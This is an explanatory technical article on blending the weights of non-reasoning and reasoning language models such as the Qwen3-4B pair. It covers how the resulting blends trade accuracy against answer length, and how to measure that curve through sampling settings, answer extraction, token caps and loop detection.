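# Measuring accuracy against reasoning length when interpolating between base and reasoning models

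## What is being interpolated and what the curve shows

A language model generates text by calculating with a large set of numbers called weights. Two models with the same architecture have the same number of weights in the same positions, so averaging their weights position by position produces a third model that runs in the same way. Model interpolation is this averaging with an adjustable share for each original model. Here, one original model answers questions directly and the other writes out a long line of reasoning first. Their blends differ in how many questions they answer correctly and how much text they generate. A plot of accuracy against length for a series of blends traces a curve from one original model to the other.

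Researchers measure the curve for two purposes. The first is to make reasoning cheaper. A model generates its output one token at a time, so long answers take more time and money, and some blend may keep most of the reasoning model's accuracy at a lower cost. The second is to find out which layers are responsible for the reasoning behaviour, which researchers can test by blending only certain layers and leaving the rest unchanged.

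### Tokens, layers and weights

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets the calculation at one position in the text use information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which then transforms each position separately. Both parts consist mostly of tables of weights. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because the choice is random, the same model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next.

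### Base, Instruct and reasoning models

Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues a passage plausibly but has had no special training in following requests. Further training on instructions and good responses turns it into an Instruct model. A reasoning model is trained to favour a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer. *QA-Merging* (2026) distinguishes long chains of thought, which are detailed and help on complex questions but take more computation and time, from short ones, which take little computation but can fail on problems that need several steps.

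Much of the evidence on interpolation comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The original Qwen3 models are hybrids that can respond with or without reasoning first, using the same weights. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest of them went through four stages of training after pretraining, two to develop a "thinking" mode and two to add a "non-thinking" one. In thinking mode, the model reasons inside a marked block, closes the block with a tag and then responds. When a user switches thinking mode off, the software places an empty block before the response, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains. Alibaba later released separate models for each mode, including Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which have about four billion weights each. The Thinking checkpoint has no mode switch, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes.

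Interpolation combines a reasoning model, the Thinking checkpoint, with a non-reasoning model, which is usually an Instruct model and sometimes a pretrained one. Papers can use "base" for either. *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Taiqiang Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for both the pretrained Qwen3-4B-Base and the hybrid Qwen3-4B, which has had its full post-training. Two curves that start from a "base" model may therefore start from very different models.

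"Non-reasoning" is also relative. On AIME'25, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, Taiqiang Wu and colleagues measured an average of 15,097 tokens per answer for the Instruct model and 22,813 for the Thinking model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 expert-written multiple-choice science questions, the averages were 570 and 9,114. So the Instruct model also works through hard mathematics at length, but without the marked block. The horizontal distance between the ends of the curve therefore depends heavily on the questions.

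### The formula

Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. The blend with mixing coefficient λ is

$$\theta(\lambda) = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{reasoning}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{non-reasoning}}$$

with λ between 0, which gives back the non-reasoning model, and 1, which gives back the reasoning model. Suppose each model had only two weights, (0.20, 0.50) in the non-reasoning model and (0.60, 0.10) in the reasoning model. At λ = 0.25 the first weight of the blend is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.30, and the second is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.40. For a real model the computer repeats this sum a few billion times. No training takes place, and the blend has the same size as its parents and the same cost per token.

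The formula also has the form θ_non-reasoning + λ(θ_reasoning − θ_non-reasoning): start at the non-reasoning model and go a fraction λ of the way towards the other. Researchers call a difference of this kind, between a further-trained model and its starting point, a task vector. Many merging methods compute task vectors from a common ancestor of the two models and so need a third set of weights. Plain interpolation does not, as Taiqiang Wu and colleagues show. For any third model θ_base whatever,

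$$\lambda\,\theta_{\text{reasoning}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{non-reasoning}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda(\theta_{\text{reasoning}}-\theta_{\text{base}}) + (1-\lambda)(\theta_{\text{non-reasoning}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

because the shares λ and 1 − λ add up to one and θ_base cancels.

Averaging two models' weights is different from averaging their answers. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, point out that the two methods are equivalent when the models differ only in a final linear layer. When all layers differ, averaging the weights typically produces a network no better than one with random weights, unless the models share part of their training history. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that weights halfway between two models will give accuracy halfway between theirs, or even a working model, so researchers have to test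 each blend.

The mixing coefficient can vary between layers. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) gives each layer its own coefficient, λ₁ to λ_L for L layers. Layer-range interpolation is a simple case that uses one value of λ inside a chosen block of layers and zero elsewhere, so the rest of the network keeps the non-reasoning model's weights.

It is doubtful that reasoning has a location that such experiments could find. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of Qwen3 Instruct and Thinking models and found differences spread densely over the whole network. When they discarded a random half of the differences and scaled up the rest, the models lost nearly all their language ability. Lan and colleagues inferred that deliberate reasoning is not a plug-in module. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues blended blocks of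 12 or 24 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-4B and inferred that the middle and later layers hold most of the reasoning pattern. The two inferences are partly compatible, because Lan and colleagues damaged language ability in general, which doesn't show which layers matter for the habit of reasoning at length.

### Reading the plot

The plot shows accuracy on the vertical axis and the average number of tokens per answer on the horizontal axis. Each point along the curve is one blend, labeled with its mixing coefficient. Points higher and further left are better because those blends are more accurate with fewer tokens.

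In an invented example, a non-reasoning model scores 50% with 4,000 tokens per answer, a reasoning model scores 70% with 16,000, and a blend of the two scores 72% with 10,000. The blend is more accurate than the reasoning model and uses fewer tokens, which makes the reasoning model a dominated point. Lan and colleagues call such a blend a Pareto improvement. The reasoning model also shows overthinking, since it uses 6,000 more tokens than the blend but is slightly less accurate. The blend is more accurate than the non-reasoning model but uses more tokens, so these two form the frontier, the set of points that no other point beats on both accuracy and token count.

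An operator can also reach an intermediate token count without averaging weights, by keeping both parents and sending each question to one of them at random. An even split would give 60% accuracy at an average of 10,000 tokens, and other proportions would give the other points on the straight line between the parents. The hypothetical blend is 12 percentage points above that line at the same token count. A blend on the line would save the operator from running two models, but it would be no more accurate than random routing at the same average token count.

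The frontier does not determine which of its members to use. That depends on how many extra tokens a one-point gain in accuracy justifies, which varies by application. For this reason, *Multi-objective Evolutionary Merging Enables Efficient Reasoning Models* treats accuracy and token count as two objectives and criticizes earlier methods for combining them into a single score.

### Scoring several answers to one question

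Answers vary from draw to draw, so evaluators sample several for each question. Here are five invented answers to a question whose correct answer is 12.

| Attempt | Final answer | Closing tag present | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | yes | 4,000 |
| 2 | 12 | yes | 5,000 |
| 3 | 7 | no | 900 |
| 4 | 7 | yes | 4,000 |
| 5 | 7 | no | 1,100 |

Mean@5 is the share of correct answers, here 40%. Pass@5 measures whether at least one answer is correct, so it is 100%. Vote@5 measures whether the most frequent answer is correct. That answer is 7, which is wrong, so Vote@5 is zero. If the three wrong answers had all been different, 12 would have won the vote and Vote@5 would have been 100%, with the other two scores unchanged. The thinking ratio is the share of answers that contain the tag marking the end of a reasoning block, here 60%, and the token count is 3,000. A benchmark's scores are the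 averages of these values over all its questions.

Mean@k estimates how often a user who asks once gets a correct answer, which makes it the natural quantity for the vertical axis. Pass@k can never be lower than Mean@k. It shows whether a correct answer lies within the model's range at all, and it has practical value mainly where someone can check the answers. With more samples than k, evaluators usually compute it from all of them, as Taiqiang Wu and colleagues do. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

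$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

or one minus the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. For the five answers above, Pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 70%.

The thinking ratio measures the format of an answer, which does not always match whether the model reasoned. In one example from Taiqiang Wu and colleagues, the model was asked whether it considered itself smart and was given three permitted replies. The Instruct model gave one of the replies and nothing more. The blend at λ = 0.4 deliberated for a paragraph, much as the Thinking model did, but ended it with a different marker instead of the closing tag, so its answer counts as having no explicit reasoning. A thinking ratio near zero therefore does not prove that a blend has stopped reasoning.

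*Unlocking Efficient Long-to-Short LLM Reasoning with Model Merging* (Han Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) instead counted an answer as reflective if it contained a phrase such as "wait" or "double-check". About 99% of answers from the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model were reflective, compared with almost none from the non-reasoning model it was merged with. Among the merged models, though, the share of reflective answers did not track accuracy.

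### From image classifiers to reasoning models

The formula and the term "mixing coefficient" appear in the 2021 work of Wortsman and colleagues on image classifiers. They took CLIP, a model that can classify pictures without task-specific training, fine-tuned it on the standard photograph collection ImageNet, and averaged the original with the result. The equally weighted average scored 86.8% on ImageNet, against 76.6% for the original and 86.2% for the fine-tuned model. Its mean accuracy on five harder or altered test sets was 76.9%, against 73.4% and 68.6%. The curve between the two models therefore rose above both endpoints on both measures. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) extended the averaging to many models fine-tuned from one pretrained start. They explained its success by saying that such models often lie in a single basin of low error, so a point between them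 also has low error.

In January 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi Team applied the idea to reasoning models in *Kimi k1.5*. The team averaged a long-reasoning model and a short-reasoning model in equal shares (interpolation at λ = 0.5 only), then plotted accuracy against token length for the averaged model and the models it was compared with. A model the team trained by reinforcement learning to shorten its answers used tokens more efficiently than the averaged model.

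In March 2025 Han Wu and colleagues at Huawei compared a range of methods for merging a reasoning model with a pretrained, non-reasoning one to shorten its reasoning. With 7-billion-parameter models, averaging the two models' weights equally shortened answers by 34.6%, but the mean score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from the reasoning model's 54.5% to 48.6%. The best of the more elaborate methods shortened answers by about 55% with no loss of accuracy. The team reported that accuracy and length both rise with the reasoning model's share of the merge, but did not chart the whole range of shares.

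In September 2025, Lan and colleagues tested seven established merging methods, including plain averaging, on Qwen3 pairs of 4 and 30 billion weights. In October, Taiqiang Wu and colleagues studied plain interpolation on the same pairs and one Llama pair, and added the experiments on layers and on the attention and feed-forward parts. Their paper appeared in the ACL 2026 proceedings the following July. Both groups found that accuracy and token count change unevenly as the coefficient λ rises. Later work has moved towards setting the coefficient layer by layer, as in *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026) and *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (November 2026). This design assumes that the layers differ in what they contribute.

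## Choosing the two models and building the blends

The first step is to check that the two models are suitable for blending. Any two models with weights of the same shape can be averaged, but some of the resulting blends generate nonsense.

### Matching architecture, tokenizer and ancestry

The two models need the same tokenizer as well as the same architecture. The tokenizer's fixed list gives each token a number, which the model uses to look up that token's row in a table. If row 5,000 belongs to "river" in one model and to a closing bracket in the other, the averaged row is useless for both. *ThinkSwitch* (Saini and Pandey, 2026), which alternates training with interpolation on the Qwen3-4B pair, lists a shared architecture and tokenizer as requirements. It adds that a model whose thinking mode is only a prompt or a switch may have no second checkpoint to blend.

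Shared ancestry matters because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping unit 17 with unit 902, along with all their connections, leaves the model's output unchanged. Two models trained from different random starts will therefore generally have unrelated units in the same position, and averaging their weights mixes those units together. Fine-tuning mostly keeps units in place, so two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model largely avoid this problem.

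Developers don't always document ancestry in full, but the weights hold some clues. Taiqiang Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, defined a gap ratio between two models A and B:

$$\sigma = \frac{\sum |W_A - W_B|}{\sum |W_A| + \sum |W_B|}$$

σ is zero for identical models and can't exceed 1. The σ between the pretrained and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B is 0.016. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues later applied the measure to the Qwen3-4B family.

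| Pair | σ |
|---|---|
| Instruct-2507 and Thinking-2507 | 0.0269 |
| Pretrained base and hybrid | 0.0326 |
| Pretrained base and Instruct-2507 | 0.0562 |
| Hybrid and Instruct-2507 | 0.0589 |
| Hybrid and Thinking-2507 | 0.0633 |
| Pretrained base and Thinking-2507 | 0.0638 |

The Thinking checkpoint may descend from the hybrid, since it is closer to the hybrid than to the pretrained base. But the margin is only 0.0005, and the Instruct checkpoint is closer to the base than to the hybrid. More clearly, Instruct and Thinking are much closer to each other than to either older model. Both may have come from a later shared checkpoint that Alibaba didn't release, although distances can't prove a training history.

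### How far apart the weights are

Lan and colleagues measured distance differently. They treated each model as one long list of numbers, took the straight-line distance between the two lists, and divided it by the length of the Instruct model's list:

$$r = \frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{reasoning}}-\theta_{\text{non-reasoning}}\rVert_2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{non-reasoning}}\rVert_2}$$

The result was 7.90% for the Qwen3-4B pair and 3.78% for the Qwen3-30B-A3B pair. The same measurement gave 0.55% and 0.63% for two pairs of 7-billion-parameter models that other people had merged successfully. The Qwen3 pairs are thus roughly 13 and 6 times further apart than those models, though a baseline of two pairs is small.

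These percentages are not on the same scale as σ. The denominator of σ adds the sizes of both models' weights, so a σ of 0.0269 means that the average difference is about 5.4% of the average size of a weight. Squaring also gives the largest differences more influence on r.

The differences are also dense, meaning that no small group of weights accounts for most of the change. Their squares have about the same distribution as the squared differences between two independent sets of bell-curve noise. The damage from discarding a random half of them is surprising because earlier researchers had discarded 99% of the differences in ordinary fine-tuned models without harm.

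Part of that contrast comes from distance alone. Suppose pruning drops each difference with probability p and multiplies the survivors by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average right. The resulting error, measured against the length of the full difference, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

At p = 0.5 this equals 1, so the pruned Qwen3-4B model ends up about 7.9% away from its target, in a random direction. At p = 0.99 it is nearly 10, but for models only 0.6% apart the error is still only about 6%. Removing half of the differences in Qwen3-4B therefore disturbs the model more than removing 99% of them in an ordinary pair. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 30-billion-parameter model also collapsed, and the error for that pair is only 3.8%.

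The collapse is weak evidence about interpolation, because random pruning moves a model off the straight line between its parent models' weights, and every blend lies on that line.

Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, reached a reassuring verdict on the same Qwen3-4B pair. They measured cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers and equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. It was above 0.99 in every layer. This sounds like the opposite of a large distance, but the figures agree. For two lists of equal length,

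$$\cos = 1 - \frac{r^2}{2}$$

so a relative distance of 7.9% corresponds to a cosine of 0.997, or an angle of about 4.5 degrees. A pair at 0.6% would have a cosine of 0.99998. Because the distance enters as a square, cosine similarity squeezes very different pairs into a narrow band just below 1. A threshold of 0.99 would still admit a pair 14% apart. Lan and colleagues call the models far apart by comparison with other merges, and Yang and colleagues call them close by comparison with unrelated directions.

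### Why closeness doesn't guarantee a working midpoint

What an experimenter really wants to know is whether the models between the endpoints work. The usual theoretical term is linear mode connectivity. Take some measure of a model's error, called the loss, and follow it along the straight line from one model to the other. The two models are linearly connected if, for every λ,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta(\lambda)) \le \max\{\mathcal{L}(\theta(0)),\, \mathcal{L}(\theta(1))\} + \epsilon$$

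where ε is a small tolerance. If the loss rises higher than that somewhere along the way, there is a loss barrier between the models.

Yang and colleagues argue that Instruct and Thinking models satisfy this condition because both come from one pretrained model and so share a basin of low loss, the explanation already given for model soups. But a basin is a connected region that can be curved like a horseshoe, in which case the straight line between its two tips passes through higher loss. Their proof rules this out by assuming that the basin is approximately convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. This assumption is very nearly the conclusion, so the proof gives a reason to expect the midpoint to work but can't replace a test.

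Distance has a similar gap as evidence. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* uses a standard approximation for the change in loss when a model's weights move by δ from a point where the loss is nearly flat:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta$$

Here H is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the curvature is 2 in one direction and 200 in another, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 in the first direction and by 1 in the second. A small displacement in a high-curvature direction can therefore ruin the model, even when a much larger one in a low-curvature direction would be harmless. Neither r nor the cosine contains any information about H.

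In practice, the blends between the Qwen3 models work. Lan and colleagues expected that the large distance between the two models might produce a barrier, but they found no catastrophic failure anywhere along the line. A blend can still do worse than both original models, even if it generates fluent text. On IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts with checkable instructions, Taiqiang Wu and colleagues measured 83.5% for the Instruct model, 86.6% for the Thinking model and 68.8% for the blend at λ = 0.5.

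A midpoint can also combine the drawbacks of its parent models. Yang and colleagues blended Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from it. On AIME 2024, the non-reasoning model scored 20.0% with 1,470 tokens per answer, and the reasoning model scored 43.3% with 17,887. The blend at λ = 0.5 used 15,330 tokens, almost as many as the reasoning model, but scored no higher than the non-reasoning model's 20.0%. Since the blend takes seconds to build, it makes sense to test the midpoint on a few dozen questions before planning a larger experiment.

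### Which non-reasoning model to start from

Yang and colleagues label Qwen2.5-Math-7B "Instruct", but it is a pretrained model. The distinction can matter a lot, as Taiqiang Wu and colleagues found when they blended Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with three non-reasoning models, each time at λ = 0.8.

| | Instruct-2507 | Hybrid Qwen3-4B | Pretrained base |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'25, Mean@64 | 80.5 | 81.9 | 67.7 |
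| AIME'25, Pass@64 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| AIME'25, tokens | 17,574 | 19,963 | 18,867 |
| IFEval, Mean@8 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 85.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Mean@8 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 62.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond, tokens | 8,427 | 8,372 | 6,790 |

The Instruct and hybrid endpoints do about equally well. The pretrained base lowers the AIME'25 score by almost 13 points, although it makes up only a fifth of the blend. The unmixed Thinking model scores 80.4 with 22,813 tokens, so blending in the base shortens answers by 17% but makes them much less accurate.

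Each blend scored 93.3 on Pass@64, meaning it solved 28 of the 30 problems at least once in 64 attempts. The blend with the base model can still find the solutions, but less reliably. Pass@64 can stay at 93.3 even when reliability falls substantially, because a model that solves a problem on only 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64.

Taiqiang Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to the base model's lack of training in following instructions. Their distance measurements support this explanation. The hybrid model blends well with the Thinking model even though it is almost as far from it (σ = 0.0633) as the base is (σ = 0.0638), and the difference between the hybrid and the base is the hybrid's post-training.

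The curve published for an Instruct model therefore can't be assumed to hold for a true base model, even within the same family and at the same λ. The experiment tested only one value of λ, so another value might suit the base model better.

Results from other pretrained endpoints are mixed. In *Outlier Matters*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) merged the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the reasoning model trained from it by plain averaging of their weights. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the base model scored 29.2% with 1,404 tokens, the reasoning model 58.3% with 3,817, and the averaged model 52.6% with 2,167. Random routing between the two parents would score only about 38% at the averaged model's token count. For the corresponding pair with 1.5 billion parameters, *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging* reports that the averaged model scored 37.5% with 3,498 tokens, which is below the score of about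 40% that random routing would give.

### Whether more elaborate merging does better

Plain interpolation competes with a family of methods built on task vectors. Task arithmetic multiplies each model's task vector by a chosen scale and adds the results to the common ancestor. With scale a for the reasoning model and b for the non-reasoning model, the result is

$$\theta_{\text{base}} + a(\theta_{\text{reasoning}}-\theta_{\text{base}}) + b(\theta_{\text{non-reasoning}}-\theta_{\text{base}}) = a\,\theta_{\text{reasoning}} + b\,\theta_{\text{non-reasoning}} + (1-a-b)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

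Setting a = λ and b = 1 − λ cancels the ancestor's weights and leaves plain interpolation. Task arithmetic usually scales both vectors equally. A scale of 0.5 gives the midpoint of the two models, and a scale of 1 gives their sum minus the ancestor, which does not lie on the line between them.

TIES is meant to reduce conflicts between the task vectors. It keeps only the largest entries in each vector, chooses by vote whether each weight goes up or down, and combines only the entries that match the chosen direction. DARE randomly prunes and rescales each vector, as described above, before adding the vectors together.

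SLERP needs no ancestor. It follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line, so that the length of the list of weights stays steady:

$$\theta(t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{non-reasoning}} + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{reasoning}}$$

where Ω is the angle between the models and t plays the part of λ. At 4.5 degrees the arc is almost straight. The halfway point on it is the ordinary average with every weight multiplied by about 1.0008. Lan and colleagues' implementation even switches to linear interpolation when two tables of weights point in nearly the same direction. For pairs like these, SLERP and plain interpolation are close to being the same method.

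Taiqiang Wu and colleagues compared the methods on the Qwen3-4B pair. The accuracy columns give Mean@64 for AIME'25 and Mean@8 for the other benchmarks.

| Method | AIME'25 | AIME'25 tokens | IFEval | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation, λ = 0.5 | 62.5 | 11,189 | 68.8 | 64.5 |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.6 | 71.0 | 12,681 | 85.9 | 66.2 |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.8 | 80.5 | 17,574 | 86.9 | 66.2 |
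| Task arithmetic, hybrid as ancestor | 61.7 | 16,594 | 39.0 | 57.4 |
| Task arithmetic, pretrained base as ancestor | 69.6 | 18,339 | 76.3 | 60.7 |
| TIES, hybrid as ancestor | 61.5 | 11,159 | 66.5 | 63.8 |
| DARE | 61.4 | 11,231 | 62.8 | 64.4 |
| SLERP | 62.6 | 10,944 | 68.7 | 65.2 |

They conclude that interpolation beats all the baselines, and at λ = 0.8 it has the best accuracy in every column. But they tried several values of λ and ran each of the other methods at one setting, taken from earlier work. At λ = 0.5, interpolation only ties with TIES, DARE and SLERP on AIME'25, so its advantage came from tuning λ.

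Task arithmetic is the exception, because interpolation at λ = 0.6 beats both versions of it while using fewer tokens on AIME'25. The large gap between those versions also shows that the two scales did not add up to one. If they had, the choice of ancestor could not have mattered, because it would have cancelled out. Those blends must therefore lie off the line between the parents.

Interpolation's lead over TIES is less complete on the 30-billion-parameter pair than the paper's summary suggests. TIES scored 70.5% on GPQA-Diamond with 6,551 tokens, while the best interpolated model, at λ = 0.95, scored 70.6% with 7,278 tokens. The blends at λ = 0.8 and 0.9 scored slightly below TIES.

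Lan and colleagues ran the fairer test, since they varied the merging strength of every method and compared whole curves. The established methods fell along a similar frontier, and none consistently beat the rest after accounting for the 90% confidence intervals. TIES did poorly on the 4-billion-parameter pair, possibly because of its settings. Lan and colleagues also invented three arbitrary recipes, one of which replaces the Instruct model's weights with the Thinking model's where the two differ most. Even these fell near the same frontier. They concluded that the choice of method matters less than the freedom to adjust its strength, which fits both sets of results.

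The case for elaborate methods is stronger when the non-reasoning endpoint is a pretrained mathematics model. On the 7-billion-parameter pair, Zhu and colleagues report that task arithmetic (53.6%, 1,769 tokens), TIES (54.5%, 1,721) and DARE (53.1%, 2,003) were all more accurate than plain averaging and used fewer tokens. Their own method, which among other things sets the coefficient layer by layer, reached 57.4% with 1,696 tokens. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, notes that methods guided by a model's internal activity can improve accuracy and shorten outputs, provided the researcher has suitable sample questions for calibration.

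However, these comparisons test plain averaging at only one blend ratio. When the non-reasoning model is itself the ancestor, its task vector is zero, so task arithmetic reduces to interpolation with λ as the scale. Under the formula Zhu and colleagues give, their "average merging" and "task arithmetic" are then two points on one curve. A full sweep of λ on this pair would show how much of the gap between interpolation and the other methods remains.

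### Spacing the blends and fixing the template

Blends are quick to build. Yang and colleagues merged the Qwen3-4B pair in about 5.3 seconds when loading the models on demand, and in less than one second with both already in memory. Testing the blends is expensive because each extra value of λ adds about 29 million generated tokens, assuming 64 answers to each of the 30 AIME'25 problems and 15,000 tokens per answer.

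An evenly spaced grid uses many of those tokens on coefficients where the model's behavior changes little. *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* argues that a merged model's outputs systematically fail to change in proportion to the coefficient, and the Qwen3 measurements support this. On AIME'25, the thinking ratio of the 4-billion-parameter blends was 1.4% at λ = 0.4, 59.6% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.6. A grid of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would have only one point between 0.4 and 0.6.

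It is better to start with steps of 0.1 or 0.2, then add blends between the neighbours that differ most in accuracy, token count or thinking ratio. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues added 0.45 and 0.55 for their larger pair, along with 0.9 and 0.95 near the reasoning end. Lan and colleagues went from 0.60 to 0.70 in steps of 0.01 and repeated each experiment 20 times. The region where results change fastest depends on the models and the benchmark, so a grid copied from another experiment may add blends in the wrong place.

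Steps as fine as 0.01 require some care with rounding. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values differ by roughly 0.4% to 0.8%. A step of 0.01 changes a typical weight in the Qwen3-4B pair by only about 0.05%, so most weights round to the same stored value in adjacent blends. The rounding largely averages out over billions of weights, but it is still safer to compute every blend directly from the two parents at higher precision and round once than to build each blend from the previous one.

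The last choice is the chat template, the text that the software wraps around a question to mark where the user's message ends and the model's response begins. The template is stored outside the weights, so interpolation doesn't average it. Of the two Qwen3 templates, only the one for the Thinking checkpoint opens the reasoning block before the model generates its first token. A blend in the middle of the range may reason at length under one template and answer directly under the other.

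All the blends, and the two parent models at the ends of the curve, should use the same template. If the template changes partway along the curve, the resulting jump in length or accuracy will look like an effect of λ. The Thinking template is the natural choice for studying how much reasoning a blend can do, though it pushes blends near the Instruct end towards reasoning. Running each parent again with its own template shows how large this effect is.

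## Sampling answers, counting tokens and drawing the frontier

To place a blend on the plot, an evaluator generates answers to a set of questions, grades each answer and counts its tokens. The settings for these steps can move a point as far as a change in λ does.

### Temperature, top-p and the number of samples

Temperature and top-p control how random the choice of each token is. A temperature of T changes the model's probabilities to

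$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

so values below 1 favour the tokens that were already likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to 91% and 9%. At temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, the model always takes the most likely token. Top-p removes the unlikely tail by keeping only the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, a top-p of 0.8 keeps two of them and a top-p of 0.95 keeps three.

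The official settings are a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for the Qwen3 Thinking model, and a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8 for the Instruct model. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues used each parent model's own settings and applied the Thinking settings to every blend, so the decoding settings change between λ = 0 and the next point on their curve.

To see how much this matters, they ran the λ = 0.4 blend of the 4-billion-parameter pair with every combination of three temperatures (0.6 to 0.7) and four top-p values (0.8 to 0.95). Its IFEval score stayed between 69.7% and 71.3%. They also tested GPQA-Diamond and judged the blend robust. They did not test AIME'25, where the same blend's answers are about twice as long and small differences in decoding can build up over more tokens.

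The number of samples per question should depend on the size of the benchmark. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues drew 64 samples per question on AIME'25 and 8 on GPQA-Diamond, for totals of 1,920 and 1,584 answers per model. Greedy decoding takes less compute because it generates only one, but Mean@k, Pass@k and Vote@k need several answers per question.

### Extracting the answer

Measured accuracy depends on the rule a program uses to find the final answer in the generated text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) applied three rules to the same set of Qwen3-8B answers to GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 grade-school word problems. Accuracy was 90.37% using the last number in the text, 87.87% using only a number that followed the benchmark's standard answer marker, and 54.59% using a looser rule that looked for certain phrases and equals signs.

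Many blends reason without closing the reasoning block, which makes them harder to score. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) scores Qwen3-4B by the last boxed answer and requires the block to be closed first. That rule is reasonable for a model that always closes the block, but only 1.4% of the λ = 0.4 blend's AIME'25 answers contain the closing tag. The rule would therefore cap that blend's score at 1.4%, whereas Taiqiang Wu and colleagues measured 55.8%. The curve would then jump sharply between λ = 0.4 and 0.6, mostly because of the scoring rule.

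A safer rule is to use the last boxed answer after the closing tag or, if there is none, the last boxed answer in the whole text. Whatever the rule, it should be the same for every blend.

### Length caps

Evaluators also cap the number of tokens that the software will generate for one answer. An answer that reaches the cap stops mid-sentence and usually counts as wrong. Verma varied only the cap when testing Qwen3-8B on GSM8K.

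| Cap (tokens) | Accuracy (%) | Answers that hit the cap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 4.85 | 99.1 |
| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 |
| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 |

The scores at the short caps barely measure the model's arithmetic ability. With thinking mode on, a cap of 256 tokens cut off every response inside the reasoning block, so the average length of the final answer was zero. Accuracy was still 8.4%, which means the extraction rule was picking correct numbers out of unfinished reasoning.

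A tight cap on answer length distorts the curve unevenly. The blends with the longest answers, often those near the reasoning end, lose the most accuracy. Their token counts also fall, because no answer can be longer than the cap. The right-hand end of the curve therefore moves down and to the left, and may bend downwards in a way that looks like overthinking. If λ = 0.8 is more accurate than λ = 1, the first thing to check is how many answers hit the cap at each.

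Verma recommends choosing the token cap on a separate set of questions, raising it until almost no answers reach it and the score has levelled off. For a series of blends, this test should use the model with the longest answers, which may not be the reasoning model. When Taiqiang Wu and colleagues blended only the first 12 layers of Qwen3-4B, the result averaged 32,151 tokens on AIME'25, against 22,813 for the Thinking model.

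### Loops

Raising the cap can't help an answer finish if the model is stuck in a loop, repeating the same passage until the software stops it. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) tested seven open-weight reasoning models on programming tasks with a cap of 32,000 tokens. On some of the harder benchmarks, more than half of a model's answers used up the cap without closing the reasoning block. Across all seven models, 94% of these overflowing answers contained a loop.

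Their detection rule, which is simple enough to reuse, takes the last 64 characters of the reasoning and finds the nearest earlier place where the same characters occur. The distance between the two is the suspected length of one cycle. The rule then follows the repetition backwards until it breaks, and reports a loop if the repeated stretch covers at least 2,000 characters and three complete cycles. These strict thresholds exclude a repeated equation or phrase.

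*SEER* (2025) used a different test, based on repeated word sequences, and classed 86.4% of 3,298 cut-off answers as loops. Twist and colleagues used greedy decoding, so their rates may not carry over to a temperature of 0.6. They also found that overflow fell sharply as Qwen3 models grew from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, so a 4-billion-parameter pair may be especially prone to it.

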